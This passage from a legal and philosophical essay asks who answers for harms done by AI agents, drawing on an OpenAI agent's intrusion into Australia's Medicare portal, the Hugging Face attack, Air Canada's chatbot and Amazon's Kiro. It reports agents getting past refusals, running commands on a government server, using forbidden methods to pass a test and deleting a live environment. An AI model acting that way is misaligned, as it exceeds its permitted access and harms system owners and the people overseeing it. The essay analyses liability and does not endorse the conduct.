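The main argument against avoiding agent words is that doing so can hide what a system did unprompted. "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" names the company but suggests that somebody ordered the hack. "A security breach occurred during testing" mentions neither the company nor the agents. It is also the closest of these wordings to "the napkin had ignited", the kind of phrase that experiments best support as reducing blame. So a newspaper that banned the word "agent" could unintentionally help the company if its reporters switched to sentences like "a security breach occurred".

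A sentence can mention both what the agents did and what the company did: "Agents that OpenAI was testing without its reasoning monitor broke into Hugging Face, although their instructions didn't allow it." Engineers learn from this that the instructions weren't enough to prevent the break-in, and other readers learn who ran the test and which precaution was missing.

Companies may have their own reasons to write more plainly. Posavec describes an experiment in which some people read an apology that presented the person apologising as the one who had done the harm. They judged the behaviour less harmful and less intentional than other readers did, and thought the person showed more regret.

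## The Medicare portal breach and hacking laws that require intent

A reporter can write either "OpenAI hacked" or "an agent hacked", but a prosecutor has to show that what somebody did fits the words of a statute. An OpenAI agent's actions in Australia raised this problem about three weeks before other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. The Australian case is simpler because the agent had an ordinary research task and nobody had asked it to hack anything.

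### What happened in Australia

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for it, publishes Medicare statistics through an online portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then gained access to the Medicare portal.

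OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or set up a way to regain access.

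Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports differing descriptions of the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal's blocks had told the agent no, and that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". His deputy, Richard Marles, compared the intrusion to scaling a fence. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend". These descriptions can all be true, because the politicians described what the agent did and OpenAI described what its staff intended.

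Marles also called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the agent's contact with three other public bodies, including the Institute, seemed entirely normal. The later timeline makes it hard to accept that the contact with the Institute was normal, because the agent had sought non-public data there too.

OpenAI discovered the breach in August while searching the records of billions of test and training runs for misbehaviour. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August, and the tabled documents show OpenAI's security team had recorded it by the 12th. OpenAI told the government on 10 September by e-mailing a public tip-off inbox. Staff at Services Australia first looked at the e-mail about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way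 too long’*, OpenAI said it had spent the weeks before the e-mail validating and investigating the facts.

Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) said it may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The government set up a taskforce, partly to consider whether anybody had committed a crime and whether to refer the matter to the police. Marles said the breach "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken".

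On 1 December, Information Age listed the results as the taskforce, a rapid review by government agencies, and more support for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. None of these determines whether anybody committed a crime. The tabled documents help explain the delay in telling the government, but they contain less evidence about intent, because OpenAI apparently learned of the intrusion only weeks after it happened.

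### What an American prosecutor would have to prove

Australian law also prohibits computer intrusions, but lawyers have argued about intent in most detail in the United States, where OpenAI is based. The main federal hacking law there is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) observes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

The Medicare facts make a useful test, if we leave aside whether American prosecutors would bring a case about an Australian server. For the CFAA offence that fits best, they would have to prove roughly the following:

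1. A person did it. The law counts companies as persons but not software, so the defendant would have to be OpenAI or somebody who works there.
2. That person accessed a computer. OpenAI's software sent the requests, so a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI accessed the server through it.
3. The access was without authorisation, or went beyond what the person was authorised to do. Anyone could use the reporting page, but not to run commands on the server behind it.
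4. The access was intentional. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, cites Justice Department guidance under which prosecutors must be able to show that the defendant knew, when gaining access, what made it unauthorised.
5. The person obtained information. The agent read non-public files.

Intent is the hard part of applying these laws. Someone at OpenAI deliberately gave the agent a lawful task and internet access, but there is no sign that anyone there ordered or expected the intrusion. If staff didn't know about the request, they couldn't have known that a server in Australia was refusing it.

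The CFAA requires more than Davidson's account of action, on which Ruth counts as having broken the vase because she meant to press the button that broke it. On that account, we could also say that OpenAI opened the Medicare files, because it meant to start the run that led to their being opened. But a prosecutor has to show that OpenAI intended the *access* and knew what made it unauthorised. OpenAI could therefore have opened the files without committing the offence.

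### Why calling it a tool is not enough

Ferguson, the head of the FTC, calls AI agents tools, which helps a prosecutor with part of the case. If the agent was only a tool, its requests to the server were OpenAI's requests, and the company can't say that somebody else made them. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, also treats computer programs as tools.

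But a tool has no intent, so anyone who relies on this description has to find the intent in the person using it. Suppose a surveyor launches his drone to photograph a client's roof, and a fault carries it over a military base with the camera still running. He didn't intend to photograph the base, and calling the drone a tool doesn't change that. If anything, it makes his position clearer, because nobody else's intent could count as his.

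### Why calling it an agent is not enough

If the system is an agent in the goal-directed sense, it has at least something resembling intent. After a refusal, it tried another way and got some of what it was after. But nobody can prosecute it. A programmer's blog post, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, concludes that the intent has to belong to a defendant, and that in these cases there isn't one.

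A prosecutor could try to attribute the AI agent's intent to the company, as American law does with human staff. Mondaq's *agentic ai and the looming problem of criminal scienter* explains that a corporation can be criminally liable for what an agent does on its behalf within the scope of his employment. ("Scienter" means guilty knowledge.) But this liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. Software isn't an employee, and it usually isn't an agent in the legal sense either. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an apparent consensus that AI agents can't be agents under the common law, which is the law judges have developed case by case.

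If we call the system a tool, we can attribute the act to OpenAI, but we have no intent to go with it. If we call it an agent, we may have something like intent, but it isn't OpenAI's. It would be equivocation to argue that OpenAI broke in because the system is only its tool, and that OpenAI meant to because the system meant to. Critics find the same kind of equivocation in some arguments about AI risk.

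### Paul Ohm's substitution

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, illustrated the gap for a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He suggested taking any of the long reports on the Hugging Face attack and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". In Johnson's account, Ohm said the result "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

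In a hypothetical version of the Medicare breach, an OpenAI employee is researching medical spending. The portal blocks his access to some of the data, so he makes the server run his own commands and reads its internal files. He would probably face charges, and a prosecutor might well pursue a case against his employer too.

The new wording leaves the events on the server unchanged but adds a person who knew what he was doing, which the real case lacks. Chalmers's method of elimination removes a word, while Ohm's exercise does the reverse and adds a fact along with the new word. The exercise is a good way to show how serious the conduct was, but it doesn't show that OpenAI is guilty of hacking.

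Ohm doesn't seem to think it does. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that Ohm agrees that what agents do isn't independent of their makers, but that his testimony focused on how poorly suited hacking laws are to extending liability to such cases. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or carelessness, when AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. He thought existing laws on negligence, defective products and unfair business practices might also apply, but that relying on them would produce "a lot of confusing case law".

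Ohm's strict rule would not cover the Medicare breach unless a statistics portal counted as critical infrastructure. That is probably the right result, since nobody was hurt.

### Whether knowledge or recklessness would do

Some lawyers think that companies now know enough about their agents to meet the intent requirement in existing law. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company this happened to could say it didn't know its agents might act that way. After a second, third or fourth case, he thinks another would probably be "at a minimum knowing".

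The Medicare breach happened before the attack on Hugging Face, so this argument is weaker for it than for later breaches. There may have been earlier signs, though. Dickinson Wright mentions a May attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Independent researchers later linked that attack to OpenAI agents, and OpenAI says it is investigating.

But a company can have seen many break-ins without knowing that a particular agent is breaking into a particular computer. Similarly, a bus company knows that some of its buses will crash this year but doesn't intend any of the crashes. Kajunju's argument would be much stronger against a developer who learned that a certain task nearly always led to a break-in and then gave an agent that task again.

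The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) points out that one CFAA offence, in section 1030(a)(5)(B), already includes a recklessness standard. It argues that a company could be liable if it deliberately disabled an AI system's safeguards and left it connected to outside networks. The firm was writing about Hugging Face, but the Medicare agent also lacked the usual safeguards and had internet access.

The blog post replies that even this offence requires intentional access, and that only the damage may be reckless. This seems the better reading of the statute. The offence is also hard to apply to the Medicare case because there was little or no damage. The agent deleted nothing and left behind at most a small test file.

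Officials have been cautious as well. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not turn to a CFAA charge for such hacks under current law. Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) reports that Kash Patel, the FBI director, wants to pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes, but not to punish people who create something lawful that a criminal then alters. The Medicare agent fits neither description, because nobody built it to commit crimes and no criminal had altered it.

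A California court may have to consider some of this first. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI in September under the state's computer-access law over the Hugging Face attack. The group wants an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The law firm Dickinson Wright notes that state hacking laws, like the federal one, generally require intentional or knowing conduct.

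### Treating intent by function

One way round the problem would be to treat an AI agent as having legal intent if its behaviour works the way intentional behaviour does. *Governing AI Agents* quotes a similar proposal from a legal writer, Fischer, who argued that if somebody uses a computer as they would a human agent, the law should treat the two the same way. Mondaq's article also mentions a possible legal fiction under which AI agents could form the required intent.

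A court might want evidence from experiments like the causal test that Kenton and colleagues proposed. Engineers could run the Medicare task again with the missing figures on a public web page. If the agent then left the server alone, this would suggest that it had broken in to get the figures. Engineers could also replace the portal's refusal with an ordinary error message, to test Albanese's assumption that the agent took the blocks to mean "no". If the agent behaved the same way after either message, it may not have registered that anything was forbidden. An agent that started to hide its tracks only after a refusal would look much more like a knowing intruder.

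Experiments like these could show that the agent was seeking access, and perhaps that it had registered the refusal, but somebody would still have to decide whether OpenAI should answer for it. The obvious rule, that a company intends whatever its agent intends, is seriously flawed because a company that had trained its agent carefully and watched it closely would be as guilty of intentional hacking as one that had taken no care at all. In practice this would be strict liability. Ohm at least proposes strict liability openly, and he would limit it to serious harm.

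Such a rule could also discourage companies from keeping good records. The reasoning an agent wrote down while working would be some of the best evidence of its intent, so a company that stored it would be collecting evidence against itself. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by going through old records, and other companies might choose not to search theirs.

*Governing AI Agents* quotes another objection, that applying agency law to AI systems assumes the systems themselves bear some responsibility. A functional test of intent doesn't require that assumption. A court could treat the agent's intent as a fact about its behaviour, like the speed of a car, and still hold only people and companies responsible.

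### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The bill would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). It would change what prosecutors have to prove about the people behind an agent and avoid the question of what the agent intended.

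The bill would set different tests for operators and developers, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Parts of the CFAA would apply to operators who knowingly run an AI agent that "recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss". Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that the agent was capable of hacking and failed to provide reasonable safeguards against it. The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either group from committing hacking offences.

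In that summary, the agent causes the damage recklessly. Taken literally, this would bring back the original problem, because a court would have to decide whether software can be reckless. Hawley's own wording is clearer. In a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". A court can judge that by asking what the users knew and what precautions they took.

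OpenAI both developed and ran the agent that entered the Medicare portal, so it would have to pass both tests. (This is hypothetical, since the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.) OpenAI knowingly ran the agent. The agent did little damage, but the CFAA counts a victim's reasonable costs of responding to an offence as a loss, and analysts at Services Australia worked overnight to respond to this one. The remaining questions would be whether it was reckless to give an agent with reduced safeguards access to the internet for a research task, whether OpenAI had reason to know that the agent could hack, and what safeguards would have been reasonable. A court could answer all of these questions without deciding whether the agent "wanted" anything.

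Hawley told the subcommittee that AI agents are "a product" and that the people who make a product recklessly should pay for the harm it does. The title of his bill, however, calls these systems agents. This inconsistency is harmless because the bill bases liability on what operators and developers know and do.

### Objections to the bill

Participants in a panel discussion in Washington on 13 October warned against automatically assigning criminal intent to a developer because an AI agent has done something unlawful (Keith 2026, *Panel*). They noted that criminal liability generally requires a particular state of mind, though some statutes accept recklessness or other standards. The warning is a good reply to anyone who treats Ohm's substitution as proof of guilt. It applies less directly to the bill, which concerns whether developers neglected safeguards and doesn't presume that they intended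 a break-in.

Even so, "had reason to know" is a low standard for a crime. A developer that didn't know its agent could hack could still be guilty if it should have known. Murphy says the bill would make the heads of large AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time". Many people would accept fining a company that should have known better, but imprisoning somebody for it is harder to justify. Requiring actual knowledge would solve this problem, but it would also reward companies for deliberately not finding out what their agents could do.

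Bailey doubts that changing the law would help, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be neutral between technologies. A special rule for AI agents would depart from that neutrality, but a general rule against careless access would cover many more people, and critics have long complained that prosecutors use the CFAA too broadly. The blog post gives the example of Tim Burke, a freelance journalist whom prosecutors indicted in 2024 over unaired Fox News footage. They said he had used credentials without authorisation, while his lawyers say that a service had posted the credentials publicly. Weakening the intent requirement for everyone could make such cases easier to bring, so the narrower rule may be safer.

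RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, compares the bill to making car manufacturers liable when a robber uses one of their cars to get away. The comparison fits cases where a criminal tells an agent to hack something, but not the Medicare breach, where OpenAI had built the agent and was running it itself, with no criminal directing it. RedState also objects that heavy penalties would slow American companies in their competition with China. That disagreement is about the law's effect on the industry, and it would remain whatever people called the software.

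The bill also faces opposition from the White House. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) contrasts Hawley's approach with the administration's preference for voluntary commitments, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright still described the bill as a proposal. RedState thought such a bill was unlikely to pass so late in the current Congress, which ends in January 2027. If the bill hasn't passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

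## The defence that the machine acted on its own

Someone who sues for damages usually doesn't have to prove that anybody intended the harm. But a company can argue that its machine caused the harm and that the company did nothing wrong. The best-known example is a dispute over two airline tickets.

In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but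 didn't give him the reduction.

The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, wrote that the airline denied liability for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but gave no reason. The tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The case became famous for this argument, but the words are the tribunal's paraphrase. The argument the tribunal attributed to the airline was broader, and would also have excused it for anything its human staff told customers.

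Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information on it, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. He found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48. Rivers awarded the difference, C$650.88, plus C$161.14 in interest and fees.

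Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The tribunal's reasoning would apply to either a language model or a program that matched keywords to ready-made answers. Sookman (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on companies' pre-programmed tools. The case barely tested the defence, because the airline offered no reasons for it. The result also depended on the airline's carelessness, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a stronger case.

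### California's ban on the defence

California has since banned a version of this defence. Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The rule, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The bill's sponsor, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, said that AI had coaxed children into self-harm and even suicide, and that the law would help ensure accountability.

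Defendants keep their other defences and can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether somebody else was partly at fault. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify this, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

Suppose a dental practice uses a software company's AI agent to manage its appointments, and the agent deletes them all. Under AB 316, the company can't defend itself by saying the agent did this autonomously. But it can try to show that a disk failure had already destroyed the records, that nobody could reasonably have expected the agent to delete them, or that the practice had ignored a warning to keep backups. The practice still has to prove its case, because AB 316 removes a defence without creating a new ground for suing.

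The law imposes something like Chalmers's method of elimination on defendants. They can't defend themselves by saying "the agent acted autonomously", and have to put their case in other terms. Often they will still have something to argue, such as "nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do". This is close to the forbidden defence, so courts will have to decide which arguments the law excludes. A sensible reading would let the company present evidence of what it knew about the agent and how it had tested it, but not use the agent's independence as an excuse in itself.

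### Why the defence is tempting

The defence resembles a legal rule. In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by another person can break the chain of causation between a defendant and the harm. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) illustrates this with Anne, who negligently spills petrol. If Bob carelessly throws a cigarette into it, Anne's spill is a cause of the fire. If he does so maliciously, the law does not treat her as a cause, even though she did the same thing in both cases.

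A very improbable event can also break the chain of causation. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers calls the two principles choice and abnormality, and finds support for both in experiments on how people judge causes.

An AI agent could be in Bob's place if a company gives it access to a customer's live database and tells it to speed up a slow search page, and the agent deletes the database. The company would like the agent to count as the malicious Bob, who broke the chain of causation because he understood what would happen and freely decided to bring it about. The company can point out that the agent was pursuing a goal and chose deletion over other options, but the careless Bob was also pursuing a goal, since he wanted to get rid of his cigarette.

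The company would therefore need to show that the system understood the harm and had something much closer to agency in the own-goals sense. Agency in the goal-directed sense isn't enough. Lawyers also use "agency" in a weaker sense that doesn't help the company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in legal discussions of causation, animals and inanimate objects can be agencies that do damage. A dog that knocks over a lamp is an agency in this sense, but that doesn't excuse its owner.

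Even a free and deliberate act doesn't always break the chain of causation. A caretaker who leaves a block of flats unlocked can't excuse himself by saying the burglar chose to come in, because burglars are the reason he should have locked the door. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies this rule to AI. It argues that if a developer builds a system with a high risk of harmful conduct, that conduct is "the very materialization of the risk the developer created". It also argues that the developer can't blame a user for failing to step in if the design hid what the system was doing. But a user who deliberately prompts a system to do harm may break the chain, though the developer may still share liability for making the system so easy to exploit.

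Companies probably have a better chance if they argue that the harm was improbable, since AB316 still lets them argue that they could not have foreseen it. But each incident weakens this argument, and Kajunju made a similar point about companies that claim not to have known what their agents might do.

### What employers answer for

Calling an AI system an agent doesn't by itself excuse its maker. Human employees are agents too, and their employers are still liable for wrongs they commit in the course of their work, a rule lawyers call vicarious liability. If a hotel porter drops a guest's laptop down the stairs, the guest can sue the hotel as well as the porter, even if the hotel trained him well.

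The hotel can be responsible even if the porter is too. Waltermann similarly calls it a misconception that we must not hold AI systems responsible because people could then hide behind them. This is right as a matter of logic, but some of the mock jurors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues did blame the company less once they had assigned some blame to the machine. A legal system that held AI responsible would have to guard against this.

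Employers aren't liable for everything their employees do. If a hotel porter borrows the hotel's van to visit his sister and hits a parked car, the hotel may not be liable, because he was on what lawyers call a frolic of his own. *Machines Without Principals* considers whether a machine could go on such a frolic, using the example of HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew. It suggests that HAL became an agent "of no one" before it began to kill. A company whose AI agents had ignored their instructions might likewise argue that they were no longer its agents.

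But disobedience isn't enough to make something a frolic. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company*, an English case of 1862, a bus company had told its drivers not to obstruct rival buses. One driver obstructed a rival anyway and caused an accident, and the company was liable because he was still doing its work, though in a forbidden way. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face resemble this driver, since they used a forbidden method to pass the test OpenAI had set them. An agent that gave up on its test and gathered passwords for the group would be closer to the porter in the van. Even so, the frolic rule makes sense for employees because they have private lives for which their employers aren't responsible. Software has no private life, so it would be odd if a company owed less because its system had strayed further from its task.

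However, the law firm Clifford Chance warns that employers' vicarious liability for their workers may not extend to AI systems. The hotel is liable because the porter committed a legal wrong, which a program can't do. Lior's *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) proposes extending the analogy so that AI systems count as agents or servants of a principal. Unless courts or legislatures do this, victims will usually have to show that the company itself was at fault, as Moffatt did, or rely on another rule, such as liability for defective products.

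### Why American agency law leaves programs out

American law doesn't recognise a program that books a hotel for somebody as that person's agent, although it seems to fit the legal sense of the word because it acts on their behalf. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which the principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so.

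Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that software can't agree to anything. They add that the law controls human agents partly by threatening them with penalties, such as having to repay money to the principal, which software doesn't care about as a person would. They conclude that AI agents are tools and that equating them with human agents is a mistake.

The Restatement's view that programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" is not firmly settled. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) points out that the Restatement says this is so only "at present" and cites a single article in support. Legal scholars disagree about whether agency law should apply to AI. Some say it is well suited to AI because it already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes to act against instructions. Kolt mentions a possible compromise in which the case for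 applying agency law gets stronger as systems become more autonomous.

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, thinks greater autonomy makes agency law less useful. A principal isn't liable for acts that go beyond the agent's authority, and the hardest cases will be those where an AI system acts beyond anybody's control. He writes that agency law also "presumes an underlying responsibility on the part of the AI system itself".

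Suppose Carla tells a booking program to find her a room for up to £200 a night, and it books one at £2,000. If the program is her instrument, the booking is hers, just as if she had typed the wrong number. If it is her agent, she can say that it exceeded its authority, and she doesn't have to pay unless she had given the hotel reason to believe that it had her permission. The hotel could then sue a human agent for wrongly claiming to act for her, but when the agent is a program, the hotel has nobody else to sue and bears the loss.

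Chesterman is right about contracts like this one. His point about authority is too broad when applied to accidents. An employer can be liable for acts it has forbidden, as the bus company was. But his point about underlying responsibility applies to accidents too, because vicarious liability normally requires an employee who did something wrong.

In Moffatt's case, it didn't matter whether the chatbot was an agent or a tool. A tool's answer would be the airline's own, and an agent would have been answering the kind of question the airline had put it there to answer. In Carla's case, £1,800 a night depends on the classification, so a dispute about it would be about more than words. Desai and Riedl would rather prevent such cases by using agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. For instance, an engineer could have the payment system refuse any charge above £200, which would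 be more reliable than telling a human assistant not to overspend.

Making the program a legal person wouldn't help Carla's hotel much either. A paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for dealing with AI agents. The law has long given legal personality to things that aren't human, including companies, Hindu idols and rivers, but it has always worked through human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question and replace. A chatbot that really was a separate legal entity would still need somebody to answer Moffatt's letters, and some money to pay him with. (Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also think the law can take account of artificial agency without granting personhood.)

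### When "tool" is the excuse

Calling a system a tool can also protect a company, by directing attention to the person who used it. In 2024, the FTC brought a case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing service. One feature generated customer reviews, and the FTC alleged that these contained specific details users hadn't supplied. It accused Rytr of giving people the means to deceive consumers.

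The FTC majority's order banned Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews. Ferguson, then one of the five commissioners, dissented, arguing that the service had honest uses, such as helping real customers draft reviews, and that an AI tool shouldn't be illegal just because somebody might use it for fraud. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set the order aside, saying that its complaint hadn't shown a violation of the law and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation.

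Ferguson's 2026 remark that the person who wields a hammer should suffer the consequences is consistent with his dissent, since Rytr's customers were using Rytr's product, whereas OpenAI was using its own. But calling software a tool doesn't settle who should answer for fake reviews. Photocopiers and counterfeit banknote plates are both tools, and we treat their makers very differently because of what the makers know and what people mostly use the products for. Without deciding whether Rytr's software was a tool, the two sides could have argued about how many customers were posting honest reviews and whether it mattered that the software invented details.

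According to The Decoder, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's engineers had let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. Four people familiar with the matter said that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate" the environment it was working in, and that a service interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied in early 2026 that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem, and that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It also denied the newspaper's claim of a second such event.

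Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same mistake, but pointed out that no person did here. Both sides can be right, because tighter access controls would have stopped Kiro from deleting the environment, and a more cautious agent, or perhaps a human engineer, might have done no harm even with the loose controls. An argument over whether the controls or the agent was *the* cause may be largely about words, like Ines and Tom's argument over the vase.

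It is still a factual question whether an AI agent with too much access is more likely than an engineer to delete a working system. Amazon could test this by asking a hundred agents and a hundred engineers to fix the same fault, with the same permissions, on practice copies of the system. If the agents deleted the system far more often, "user error" would be a poor explanation of the risk, even if a user had made an error. Amazon's remedy, mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to live systems, is sensible whatever the result.

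A similar argument followed in March, after outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. According to CNBC, Fortune added, somebody deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that its systems had let a "user error" by an engineering team do more damage than it should have.

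In both disputes, the users were Amazon's own staff, so blaming "user error" doesn't move responsibility outside the company, though it does protect the reputation of Amazon's AI tools. If another company's engineers had the same accident with Kiro, Amazon could make the same argument, and that company might have to bear the loss. AB 316 wouldn't stop Amazon from arguing this, because the law lets defendants show that somebody else was at fault. Blaming the user is fair when the user was careless, but less fair when the maker could easily have prevented a mistake it knew users were likely to make.

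### Whether a law should define agency

A legislature could try to end these arguments by defining an AI agent and attaching liability to the definition, but neither California nor the European Union has done so. Both mention autonomy in their definitions of AI without setting a level at which a system becomes an agent. California's definition covers any system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and works out from its input how to produce its output. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which its preamble explains as some degree of independence from human involvement.

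The AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems to be in proportion to their risks, context and level of autonomy. Systems mostly count as high-risk because of their purpose, such as choosing job applicants, but those with more autonomy require more work from the people overseeing them. The defence that AB 316 bans would have the opposite effect, because a company could reduce its liability by giving its system more autonomy.

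It seems better to decide who pays after an accident without considering whether the system was an agent. If liability depended on a threshold of agency, both sides would have a reason to spend months arguing about whether the system crossed it, and companies would have a reason to design or describe their products to fall on the side that cost them less. A firm could advertise an "autonomous agent" and then defend it in court as a "software tool". Relabelling would not have helped the company in Moffatt's case, where the questions were whether it took reasonable care and whether the customer reasonably relied on the answer.

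Regulators who write rules about precautions can't ignore agency so easily, because they have to decide in advance which systems need close supervision. But they can ask whether a system can spend money, run code or delete records, and how long it works before anybody checks. These questions would also help when a maker blames the user, an excuse that AB 316 doesn't bar. If a coding agent deletes a live system, for example, a court could ask why the product allowed the deletion without a second person's approval.
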